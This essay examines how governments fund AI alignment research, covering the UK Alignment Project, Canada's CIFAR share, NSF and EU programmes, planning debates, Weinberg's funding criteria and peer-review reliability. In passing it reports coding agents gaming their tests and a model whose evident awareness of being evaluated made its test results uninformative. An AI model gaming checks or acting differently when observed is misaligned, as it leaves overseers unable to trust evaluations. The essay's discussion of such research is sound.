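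AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome by 19 November 2025. It announced the awards in February 2026, although the winners may have known earlier.

A successful applicant signs a funding agreement whose terms are usually not negotiable. AISI pays monthly for completed work, once it receives reports against agreed milestones, and the research sponsor typically holds a monthly call with the team. If the team cannot complete the project, the funders may, after a formal review, end the award or ask for part of the money back. In American legal terms, this looks more like a cooperative agreement than a grant, since the agency stays involved throughout.

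The researchers own whatever they invent, and the fund receives a free worldwide licence to use it, much as Bush proposed in 1945. AISI settles any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on who is paying. Companies can also apply, but they may receive venture capital instead of a grant, and the investor then takes a share of the company. Private investors presumably make those investment decisions themselves.

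### The missing second round

When AISI announced the first awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026, but they did not. By August, according to the UK government's page for the fund, AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The notice gives no reason for the delay. Several of the people behind the first round had left or were leaving by then. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced a move back to California for family reasons and plans to start an alignment research nonprofit while continuing to advise the institute. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team and the startup Timaeus had formed a new nonprofit called Sequent. The timing is the only evidence that these departures delayed the second round, and a shortage of money or a change of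 plan would explain the delay equally well.

The change does show that little obliges the fund to continue, whereas Bush's first principle was stable funding. The Alignment Project's rules mention future rounds but set no dates. A mathematician who relied on a government announcement and spent the spring of 2026 preparing to move into alignment had nothing to apply for by August.

### How Canada takes part

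National partners can contribute to the fund and still keep the money in their own countries. Canada did this through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity funded by the governments of Canada, Alberta and Quebec, and by foundations, companies and individuals.

The Canadian government set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2024 and divided the research between two organisations. According to Academica's *Canada launches AI-focused institute*, CIFAR steers projects proposed by researchers, with C$27 million of federal money, and the National Research Council, a federal agency, oversees the government's own research. Elected politicians therefore set the amount and the broad subject, and left CIFAR, which is outside government, to decide the rest of its part.

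Two professors direct CIFAR's programme: Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist in Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor in Montreal. A research council advises CIFAR on running it. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists eleven members, including the two directors. Eight of the eleven have posts or research chairs at Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The rest come from CIFAR itself, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. CIFAR filled three seats through an open call, which asked for a CV and a statement of at most 250 words. The council meets monthly by video, and its members receive a small honorarium.

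CIFAR's C$1 million paid for four Canadian projects in the first round. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR would need more money or have to choose among them. One of the four, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, concerns failures so rare that ordinary testing would never reveal them. If a model misbehaves once in ten million conversations, a laboratory that tests a hundred thousand will probably see nothing wrong. Jiang plans to estimate such rates with statistical tools already used for rare events in other fields.

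Three of the four winners hold research chairs that CIFAR already supports, and all three belong to institutes with members on the council. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because Canada has deliberately concentrated its AI researchers in those institutes, and a council with no links to them would have few experts to draw on. Still, this is the difficulty Truman described in 1947, on a smaller scale. It is also unclear from CIFAR's announcement whether its council, AISI's panels, or both in turn picked the four.

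Because CIFAR reserved its Alignment Project money for Canadian research, a proposal from Toronto could draw on funds that an equally good one from Nairobi could not. The project's reserved money goes to countries that can afford to contribute, whereas Kilgore wanted fixed shares for every state so that research money would reach places that usually missed out.

### Other public money

AISI runs smaller funds of its own. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with awards of £50,000 to £200,000, and UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists alignment as one of its four priorities, along with safeguards against misuse, methods of controlling AI, and the resilience of infrastructure. As in the Alignment Project, applicants submit an outline, get help from a research sponsor and then submit a full application. The process is meant to be quicker, and AISI's *Grants*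 promises a decision within four weeks of the full application. An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supported 20 projects on the risks AI poses to systems such as financial markets, hospitals and power grids. That work is further from alignment, because an AI system can do exactly what its users intend and still destabilise a market.

In the United States, NSF came close to an alignment programme in 2023 with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it funded jointly with the foundation Open Philanthropy. The first awards totalled $10.9 million. The programme covered the safety of machine learning systems in general, so only some of that money went to alignment in the narrower sense. NSF also funds relevant work through its ordinary computer science programmes, where whether a grant on, say, the reliability of language models counts as alignment depends on the definition used. It is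 therefore hard to produce a reliable total for NSF's alignment funding.

The same problem arises in the European Union, which pays for most of its AI research through Horizon Europe, its general research programme for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission drafts the calls, representatives of the member states vote on them, and independent experts score the proposals. But the European Research Council, which is also part of Horizon Europe, sets no topics in advance. Panels of scientists choose its projects, under a governing council that also consists of scientists. Among today's large public funders, it is probably the most similar to Bush's foundation. A researcher could win money for alignment from either source, but it would appear in the accounts as computer science, mathematics or perhaps philosophy.

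### What others have proposed

Three American proposals would put very different people in charge.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a week before the Alignment Project opened. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* described the plan as a call for similar funding. The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model), control, and resistance to deliberate attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would lead it, with help from NSF and the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, then called CAISI. DARPA's programme managers would then choose the projects, as they normally do. The plan names no sum and could not have provided the money itself, which has to come from an appropriation or an agency's existing budget.

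A few weeks earlier, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, had published a more detailed scheme, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025). It starts from the same gap in the market that other advocates of public funding describe. "Assurance" here is broader than alignment and includes the security of computer chips and the theft of models as well as the behaviour of AI agents.

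Under this scheme, the White House's science office and NSF would set the priorities and publish a yearly survey of progress. DARPA and NSF would jointly lead a consortium of agencies, universities and AI companies, using flexible contracts that avoid many ordinary government purchasing rules. The companies would contribute computing power and access to their models. In return, they would get early access to the results, full rights to use them commercially, and publicly funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges".

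This is the only one of the three proposals that deals with access, which neither Kilgore's foundation nor Bush's could have guaranteed. But a company's deployment challenges are the problems it has most reason to solve with its own money, so the consortium could end up paying for research that would have happened anyway. Kraprayoon argues, probably rightly, that firms need some such benefit before they will cooperate. Whether the public gets enough in return would depend on how much of the research agenda the companies could influence.

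The scheme also includes an NSF fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including grants. Some fellows would be doctoral students and young researchers. Others would serve fixed terms as programme managers, awarding small, fast grants through EAGER and RAPID, two existing NSF schemes that do not require outside review. A specialist on leave from a university could therefore approve a project within weeks, without a panel. In support, Kraprayoon cites an earlier NSF scheme of this kind, in which more than 10 percent of projects had links to transformative results. That figure is hard to judge without the equivalent for grants that went through ordinary peer review.

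Kraprayoon thinks agencies could start immediately by moving 5 to 10 percent of their AI research money and running the fellowship as a pilot for $5 million to $10 million. Congress could later help the fellowship survive staff changes by naming it in law and appropriating money for it.

The third proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The head of a federal department is normally a secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, so a political appointee would probably lead the new department, within limits set by Congress. The department might award research grants or mainly enforce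 the ban, and those tasks require different staff.

The table sets each fund and proposal against the five decisions. For the proposals, it shows what would happen if the government adopted them.

| Fund or proposal | How much to spend | Which questions | Which projects | When to stop | Who appoints and dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Each partner sets its own contribution | AISI, with outside advisers | AISI staff make the shortlist; an unnamed board decides; partners may score separately | The funders, after a formal review | Rules for appointing the board not published |
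| CIFAR's part in it | Canadian government funds the programme; CIFAR committed up to C$1 million | AISI's call, limited to Canadian research | Division between CIFAR and AISI not published | Second year optional; who decides is not stated | CIFAR recruits some council members by open call |
| AISI Challenge Fund | UK government | AISI | AISI, in two stages | AISI, under the funding agreement | UK government, through AISI's parent department |
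| NSF programmes | Congress | NSF officials, within the law | NSF officials, usually after peer review | NSF | President appoints the director and the board |
| Horizon Europe | European Parliament and member states | Commission and member states; applicants themselves at the European Research Council | Panels of outside experts rank the proposals | The Commission or its agencies | Commission, which also appoints the European Research Council's governing scientists |
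| AI Action Plan | No sum proposed; Congress or existing budgets | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | DARPA's programme managers, in all likelihood | The same managers, in all likelihood | Existing rules for each agency |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | About $40 million a year for the fellowship; no total for the consortium | White House science office and NSF | Fixed-term managers for small grants; DARPA and NSF lead the consortium | Not specified | Agencies recruit the managers |
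| Sanders and Casar bill | Research budget not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Normally the president, with the Senate's consent |

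## How research priorities are set

AISI's own staff chose the questions for the Alignment Project. The chemist Michael Polanyi doubted that any central body could choose research questions well. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he argued that scientists already coordinate their work with nobody in charge, and that anyone who tried to direct them would mostly get in the way.

### Polanyi and Bernal

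Polanyi asked readers to imagine a group of people who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If an organiser gives each helper a share of the pieces to work on alone, they will make almost no progress, because few of one person's pieces fit together. If they all work at one table, everyone sees each new piece go in and looks for the next one that can now be placed. A director would only slow them down, because the group could then do no more than the director could think of.

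Scientists follow each other's work by reading published results. Each researcher knows better than any official which problems suit their skills, and picks one based on what others have just found. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment and compared it to a market, in which buyers and sellers adjust to prices.

Polanyi thought funders could rely on the same process. Each scientist can judge only a tiny part of science, but that part includes neighbouring fields. A physicist can assess some chemistry and a chemist some biology, so these overlapping judgments spread a common standard of merit across science. Funders who follow that standard will move money from exhausted fields to growing ones. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but he thought the risk was worth taking.

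Michael Polanyi drew some of his evidence from his own life. In January 1945 a BBC panel asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb followed within months. If they could not foresee it then, Einstein could not have foreseen it forty years earlier. But the American government had already chosen the bomb as a goal, and physicists reached it in a few years, which also suggests that directed research can work once the basic science exists.

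Later in 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi, a professor of chemistry at Manchester, helped to write the list for chemistry and thought the result vague and trivial. It called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester ever mentioned it to him. He concluded that a central authority could not improve on what scientists do spontaneously, though one advisory exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

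Polanyi's main opponent was J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist. In *The Social Function of Science* (1938), an essay he expanded into a book the next year, Bernal argued that hunger and much disease continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He wanted a well-funded scientific drive against the evils that still seemed incurable, and he thought science could not fully serve humanity under capitalism.

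According to Times Higher Education, Bernal's side accepted that science could never be "administered as part of the civil service". They wanted people with a wide knowledge of both science and social needs to choose the priority areas and keep a balance between basic and applied work. Bernal described the daily life of science much as Polanyi did, as willing collaboration in which people follow advice rather than orders. The two men disagreed over whether anyone should compare scientists' combined choices with society's needs and change the balance.

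Polanyi had reasons to fear where this might lead. Fehér notes in *Science and Liberalism* that a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union made a strong impression on Polanyi, who later pointed out that the Soviets had stopped research in genetics for 25 years. But planning was not limited to the Soviet Union. A writer in The New York Review of Books credits Bernal with foreseeing administrative methods that most industrial countries were adopting by the mid-1950s. Pielke (*In Retrospect*, 2014) finds it ironic that Tom Coburn, a conservative Republican senator, was making similar demands of the NSF in 2011.

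### A field with a deadline

Polanyi made an exception for emergencies, when scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest. He did not explain who would declare an emergency, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether alignment qualifies.

Outside an emergency, his system has no timetable. Researchers move towards the problems where they expect the best discoveries, and awkward or tedious questions go unstudied until somebody finds them interesting. In most sciences a ten-year wait does little harm. But if companies put AI agents in charge of hospital records while nobody was studying how to tell when an agent is hiding a fault, the public would suffer the consequences.

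Mutual adjustment also requires scientists to see one another's results. Polanyi insisted on free publication, but frontier labs do not publish everything they learn, so a university researcher might spend two years on a method that a lab has already tried and abandoned. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, recommends taking Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously while moderating his main conclusions. This seems right for alignment, because the free exchange that Polanyi wanted to protect from governments is already incomplete.

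Bernal's approach deals better with the public danger, because a planner can pay people to study a dangerous gap in knowledge. It is not clearly better at meeting the deadline. Planners can speed up research only if they know roughly which results they need, as the users of wartime radar did, and nobody knows which line of alignment research will succeed. A five-year plan written in 2021 would also have predated ChatGPT and the coding agents that now game their tests.

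One workable compromise may be to specify the problem and leave the method to the researchers, as Vannevar Bush's wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development did in its contracts. An alignment fund could list the dangers it wants researchers to study and keep some money for ideas outside that list.

### Weinberg's criteria

In "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, proposed a method for deciding how much money each field of research should get. The paper is available in the National Institutes of Health's anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*. American research spending had risen from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, so officials had rarely needed to choose between whole fields. Weinberg expected this to end. He warned that if scientists refused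 to choose, the appropriations committees and the budget office would choose for them.

His two internal criteria concern how well people can do the research:

- Is the field ready, so that more effort would produce results?
- Are its scientists really competent?

His three external criteria concern why anyone should pay for it:

- Technological merit: does the research serve a practical goal that is itself worthwhile?
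- Scientific merit: how much does it contribute to neighbouring sciences?
- Social merit: how much does it serve human welfare and society's values?

Specialists can answer the internal questions because they know the problems and the people, but Weinberg thought they could not settle the external ones. He argued that a panel of oceanographers will always find that oceanography deserves more money, and that on such panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He blamed this partly on self-interest and partly on assumptions that people in a field share and no longer notice. Referees check whether a paper follows the field's rules, not whether the rules make sense. Scientists in neighbouring fields can also judge scientific merit, as he defined it, more easily, because they know whether they use the results. He therefore wanted some of them on every panel.

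Weinberg applied the criteria to five fields. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but he rated it poorly on all three external criteria and complained that it used up brilliant scientists whom other fields needed. He rated his own field, nuclear energy, very highly, while admitting that he was biased. He thought engineers could develop reactors with a practically unlimited fuel supply within ten or fifteen years. Such reactors still provide very little of the world's electricity, so his own panel would have benefited from including scientists from neighbouring fields.

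The criteria have lasted fairly well. The physicist Victor Weisskopf disagreed with Weinberg on one important point but accepted all three external criteria in Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters*. Forty years later Bromley (2003), in *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, recommended them, drawing on his experience as science adviser to the first President Bush. Their main weakness is that a discovery's usefulness often becomes clear only long afterwards. Weinberg conceded this and said society should support small-scale research on the internal criteria alone. A £200,000 grant for alignment theory would qualify, but a £40 million programme would have to be justified on external grounds.

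### Dividing £100 million

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government has £100 million to divide among interpretability, mathematical guarantees and behavioural testing. Mathematical guarantees would prove that a system cannot behave in certain ways. Behavioural testing puts models in realistic situations and records what they do. The table shows each one's score from 0 to 10 on Weinberg's criteria, and how a scientist, an agency and a legislator might each divide ten points of weight among those criteria. Social merit here means protection for the public over the next few years.

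| Criterion | Interpretability | Guarantees | Testing | Scientist's weight | Agency's weight | Legislator's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| People | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Technological merit | 6 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Scientific merit | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Social merit | 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives a total for each field. With the scientist's weights, interpretability gets 10 + 16 + 6 + 32 + 4 = 68, guarantees get 64 and testing gets 57. The three totals add up to 189. If the money is divided in proportion to the totals, interpretability receives 68/189 of it, or £36 million.

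| Whose weights | Interpretability | Guarantees | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | £36 million | £34 million | £30 million |
| Agency | £33 million | £24 million | £43 million |
| Legislator | £29 million | £21 million | £50 million |

The legislator gives testing £20 million more than the scientist does, although they agree on every score. In practice they would disagree about the scores too. A legislator who thinks decades ahead might score guarantees 9 for social merit instead of 3, because a proof could hold in situations that no tester thought of. The legislator's split would then be £24 million, £35 million and £41 million, with guarantees getting slightly more than the scientist gave them.

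The allocation also depends on the rule for turning totals into money. Proportional shares give every field some money. If the government instead gave everything to the field with the highest total, the scientist would fund only interpretability, the other two would fund only testing, and nobody would fund guarantees.

Weinberg's reasoning suggests that different groups should score different criteria. Specialists could score a field's readiness and the competence of its researchers, researchers in neighbouring fields could score scientific merit, and officials who will use the results could score technological merit. Elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much weight social merit gets, since that is a question about values, but they have no particular claim to judge whether a field such as interpretability is ready.

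### What experts agree on

The broadest attempt to agree on priorities began in April 2025, when more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore. Eight academics had drafted a list from existing agendas, including those of AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants commented over several rounds, and the drafters aimed to keep the points of broad consensus. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), has three parts, on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. It leaves out research on policy.

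A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The paper adds a fourth part on society's resilience, because incidents of misuse and malfunction have shown that prevention alone is not enough. It also calls for tests that still work when a model recognises them, secure ways for outsiders to examine models, and methods for checking the AI systems that labs now use to supervise other AI systems.

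Behavioural testing shows how quickly such priorities can change. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. This would justify a lower readiness score for testing in the example above. Cutting that score from 8 to 4 moves only about £3 million away from testing under the agency's weights, but an official who no longer trusted the tests would also lower their score for technological merit.

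The organisers of the 2026 meeting reported a high level of agreement among experts. That is real but limited evidence, because the participants commented on a draft and did not vote, and the drafters were looking for points of consensus. The 2026 summary sets out urgent research in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, without ranking the areas or dividing money among them. Weinberg wrote that "a real choice alienates the party that loses", and it is easy to agree on a list like this because nobody's field loses by it.

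Research agendas differ in where they draw the field's boundaries. The 2025 drafters acknowledged that researchers use different definitions and classifications, and offered their own only to avoid confusion. AISI's alignment agenda, which emphasises scalable oversight, is much narrower than the Singapore list. The Singapore priorities also include screening orders for synthetic DNA and removing images of child abuse from training data. Both are important, but neither would make an AI agent less likely to deceive its user. A government with £100 million to spend could fund very different programmes depending on which agenda it followed.

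A survey asking alignment researchers to divide a fixed budget would reveal more about these differences than another round of comments, though whoever ran it would first have to decide which researchers to ask.

### Who counts as a peer

The contributors to the 2026 list include professors, officials from the Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Huawei, and a member of the campaign group ControlAI. In physics, Polanyi's chains of neighbours would separate the specialists in such a group from the interested outsiders, because universities and journals have judged physicists for generations. The field of alignment is too young for its researchers to be sorted this way, and it draws on computer science, mathematics, economics and philosophy. Companies and nonprofits also do much of the work, often without submitting it to a journal.

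Under a narrow definition, a peer is someone with a record of alignment research. These people know which methods have failed, but nearly all of them believe the problem is serious, so a panel of them is unlikely to ask whether the field deserves its money. Under a broad definition, any good machine learning researcher would qualify, but some of these researchers regard loss of control over AI as far-fetched and might reject a proposal before considering its method. Polanyi observed that few laboratories would accept a student of extrasensory perception, because scientists turn away ideas that seem implausible to them, but experts in alignment have not yet agreed on what is plausible.

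Lab employees are the hardest case, because excluding them over their employers' commercial interests would also lose knowledge that no professor has.

In a small field, experts also tend to recommend their own approaches. One of the 2026 priorities is to make guardrails for agents safer by using AI systems that do not act on their own. Yoshua Bengio, one of the steering committee's 14 members, founded LawZero, which develops such systems. Nothing suggests that he pushed the item through, and he presumably founded LawZero because he thought the idea was good. But this kind of overlap is why Weinberg wanted people from neighbouring fields on the panel. For alignment, they might be statisticians, cryptographers and engineers who certify aircraft software.

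### The price of changing direction

A funder that has chosen its priorities still needs researchers to work on them, and many of the researchers it wants are busy with other topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get them to switch. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose almost any medical topic, but it also issues calls for research on particular topics, with money set aside for each. Congress prompts some of these calls, often after lobbying by patient groups. Others, according to agency staff, fill gaps where NIH has no active grants. The Royal Society attempted something similar in 1945, but without money attached.

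Myers studied several hundred calls from the late 2000s. A computer program compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, rating two documents as similar if they shared many terms and giving rare terms more weight. Myers then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on this similarity and on the money available, accounting for how many rivals the scientist expected to apply.

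A topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the most similar 1 percent of scientists had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. An abstract of the working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year.

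One standard deviation is a short distance between research projects. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys would be a fairly close next project. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, and most outsiders would struggle to see why it should cost four times as much. But a single piece of lab equipment can cost more than $100,000, and scientists also have specialised knowledge and strong preferences.

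Targeted calls are expensive but not wasteful. The working paper found that their costs and benefits were about the same as those of open competition. In the published version, Myers thought the benefits might outweigh the extra cost, because the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive.

These results come from medicine, and some researchers can change direction for less money. A mathematician who moves into alignment needs no new laboratory, and the Alignment Project supplies computing power. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot* describes how the physicist Raizen changed fields using unrestricted money from an endowed chair. He didn't need expensive new equipment, which he said would have been a barrier. He advises phasing out the old subject slowly while adding the new one.

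An alignment fund should therefore look first for researchers whose work is already close to alignment, and describe its problems in the terms they use. The Canadian project on rare failures, which uses borrowed statistical tools, is a good model. Students and young researchers are probably cheaper to attract than professors, since they have less existing work to give up.

The fund can make its offer more attractive by awarding larger grants or by accepting more applicants. A £500,000 grant with a 10 percent chance of success is worth £50,000 on average to an applicant. The fund could quadruple that value by raising the grant to £2 million or the chance of success to 40 percent. Both options cost the same per applicant, but the second supports four times as many people. The Alignment Project accepted only about 7 percent of its applicants, and its short awards leave little time to phase out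 one subject and learn another.

AISI received 800 applications in six weeks, which suggests that many researchers are willing to work on alignment. This does not show how much applicants would have to change their research, since some may have been studying language models for years. AISI could measure this by comparing applicants' earlier papers with its agenda, as Myers did for NIH.

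## Choosing projects by peer review

A fund that attracts enough good researchers has to turn most of them away. AISI's own staff did most of the selection for the Alignment Project. The big American science agencies rely more on peer review, and their decades of records make it possible to check how well reviewers' scores predict results.

### From submission to decision

Suppose the computer scientist in the earlier example sends NSF the $600,000 proposal on catching agents that game their tests. It goes to a programme officer, who may be a permanent employee or a professor on loan from a university. The officer checks that the proposal follows the rules and picks the reviewers, traditionally at least three from outside the agency. The applicant's recent co-authors and close colleagues cannot serve.

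Each reviewer comments on the proposal's intellectual merit and its likely benefits to society, and rates it on a five-step scale from Excellent to Poor. The reviewers often then meet as a panel to compare proposals and sort them into rough groups. The panel advises the programme officer, who recommends what to fund. The officer might pass over a well-rated proposal because NSF already supports two like it, or recommend one with mixed ratings because nobody else is working on its question. A more senior official normally has to approve the recommendation.

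Most research on peer review concerns NIH, which uses a more formal scoring system. According to Pier (2017), NIH was spending more than 80 percent of its $30.3 billion budget on peer-reviewed grants. Officials send each application to a study section, a panel of perhaps 20 scientists. Usually three members read the application closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and the panel discusses roughly the better-scoring half of its applications. Every member then scores each application discussed, and NIH converts the average into a percentile by comparing it with the panel's other recent applications. An application at the 8th percentile scored better than 92 percent of them.

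For years, many NIH institutes published a cut-off score, called a payline, and funded nearly every application that beat it, though staff could make some exceptions. In late 2025, NIH told its institutes to stop relying on paylines, which gave officials more freedom to depart from reviewers' scores. A proposal would also make peer review advisory.

### Do better scores lead to better research?

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the work that followed. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents building on the research. The link held up when Li and Agha accounted for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. The panels therefore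 apparently did more than reward famous scientists, whose work attracts citations anyway, and saw something in the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They found that among the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, the scores poorly distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. They argued that this is the range that matters, because NIH can often fund only about a tenth of the applications it receives.

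Both results can be right. Li and Agha's figures imply that two grants three percentile points apart differ by about 5 percent in citations on average. Individual grants vary far more than that, since one may lead to a famous paper and another to nothing. A 5 percent difference can be detected across thousands of grants, but it is almost no help to an official choosing between two.

The narrower range of scores also weakens their correlation with later success. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it is a much weaker predictor of who will score the most points. If review scores had a correlation of 0.3 with later success across all applications, and both followed a bell curve, the correlation among the top-scoring fifth would be only about 0.15. The reviewers would be just as good at their job, but the comparison would no longer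 include the weak applications that are easy to tell from strong ones.

Neither study could measure what the rejected projects would have produced. Citations are also a doubtful measure of alignment research. A popular test of AI agents might be cited thousands of times, while a method that prevents one dangerous kind of deception might interest only the few engineers who need it.

### How often reviewers agree

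If two qualified reviewers give the same proposal very different scores, at least one score is a poor guide to its merit. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality, in either scores or written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it.

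This was a hard test, because all 25 applications had eventually won NIH money. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, one group was funded on first submission and the other only after revision. The reviewers therefore had to distinguish excellent applications from good ones, and they might well have agreed about bad ones.

Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement of 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had read the same applications was −0.05. An official who sees only one panel could easily mistake its consensus for certainty, when another panel would have reached a different one.

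Reviewers are least likely to agree on whether to fund the best applications, where agreement matters most. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measured how often pairs of reviewers would have put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. They did so for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. The reviewers' scores were closer together for the best applications, but many scores fell near the funding line, so a small difference was enough to change the result.

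*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found generally very high agreement among reviewers in a large European fellowship and training programme. About three experts scored each proposal separately, then met to settle on a joint score. This finding is hard to compare with the NIH results because the statistics and procedures differ, but it suggests that low agreement is not inevitable.

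### The arithmetic of noise

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from who the reviewers were, how they felt that day and other chance factors. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). At the three funders with the clearest figures, the reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29.

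Averaging several reviews cancels out some of the noise. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of r = 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43, and the average of ten has 2 / 2.8 = 0.71. By the usual standard, good reliability starts at 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that to reach 0.75, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam, another health funder, would need 14. The two funders used between four and five.

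The table shows what this means for a fund that receives 100 proposals and pays for the ten with the highest average scores, if quality and scores both follow a bell curve and reviewers share no bias.

| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability | How many of the ten best proposals win, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 6 |

Even three noisy reviewers do much better than chance. They would fund four of the ten best proposals, compared with one if ten were picked at random, and fewer than one in ten of their awards would go to a proposal of below-average quality. But they would still miss the other six, and their scores are a poor guide to quality near the cut-off. If one proposal's average score from three reviewers is a quarter of a standard deviation higher than another's, the chance that it is the better proposal is about 56 percent.

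More reviewers would help, but experts' time is scarce, especially in a small field. Ten reviews for each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would come to 8,000. Funders could instead give every application a quick check and save the ten reviews for the 101 on the shortlist, which would take about 1,000 reviews. But the quick check may also be noisy, and good ideas rejected at that stage would never get a full review.

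Hesselberg and colleagues found little support for the idea that funders could reduce disagreement by retraining or replacing a few reviewers. Stable habits of particular reviewers accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in disagreement. The individual application accounted for far more, and the largest part was unexplained. Hand-picked subject experts disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers, which surprised the researchers, while reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed about 6 percent less. Clearer criteria and more structured forms would probably help a little.

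Some disagreement among reviewers is useful, because those who always agree may all be missing the same fault. Some programme managers look more closely at a proposal when its reviewers disagree.

### Biases that reviewers share

Averaging reviewers' scores reduces only the errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. If all ten reviewers on a panel undervalue unusual ideas, their average scores for those ideas will be reliable but too low.

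Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested for this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a real grant competition at a leading American university and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured novelty by looking for combinations of medical keywords that had not appeared in earlier research. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough to see the flaws.

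Reviewers could be right to give novel proposals lower scores, since many new ideas fail. Boudreau and colleagues thought it more likely that reviewers had trouble assessing unfamiliar ideas, but they did not track which projects succeeded. An alignment fund should still worry about this, because its most useful grant might go to an idea from economics or cryptography that no current alignment researcher has tried.

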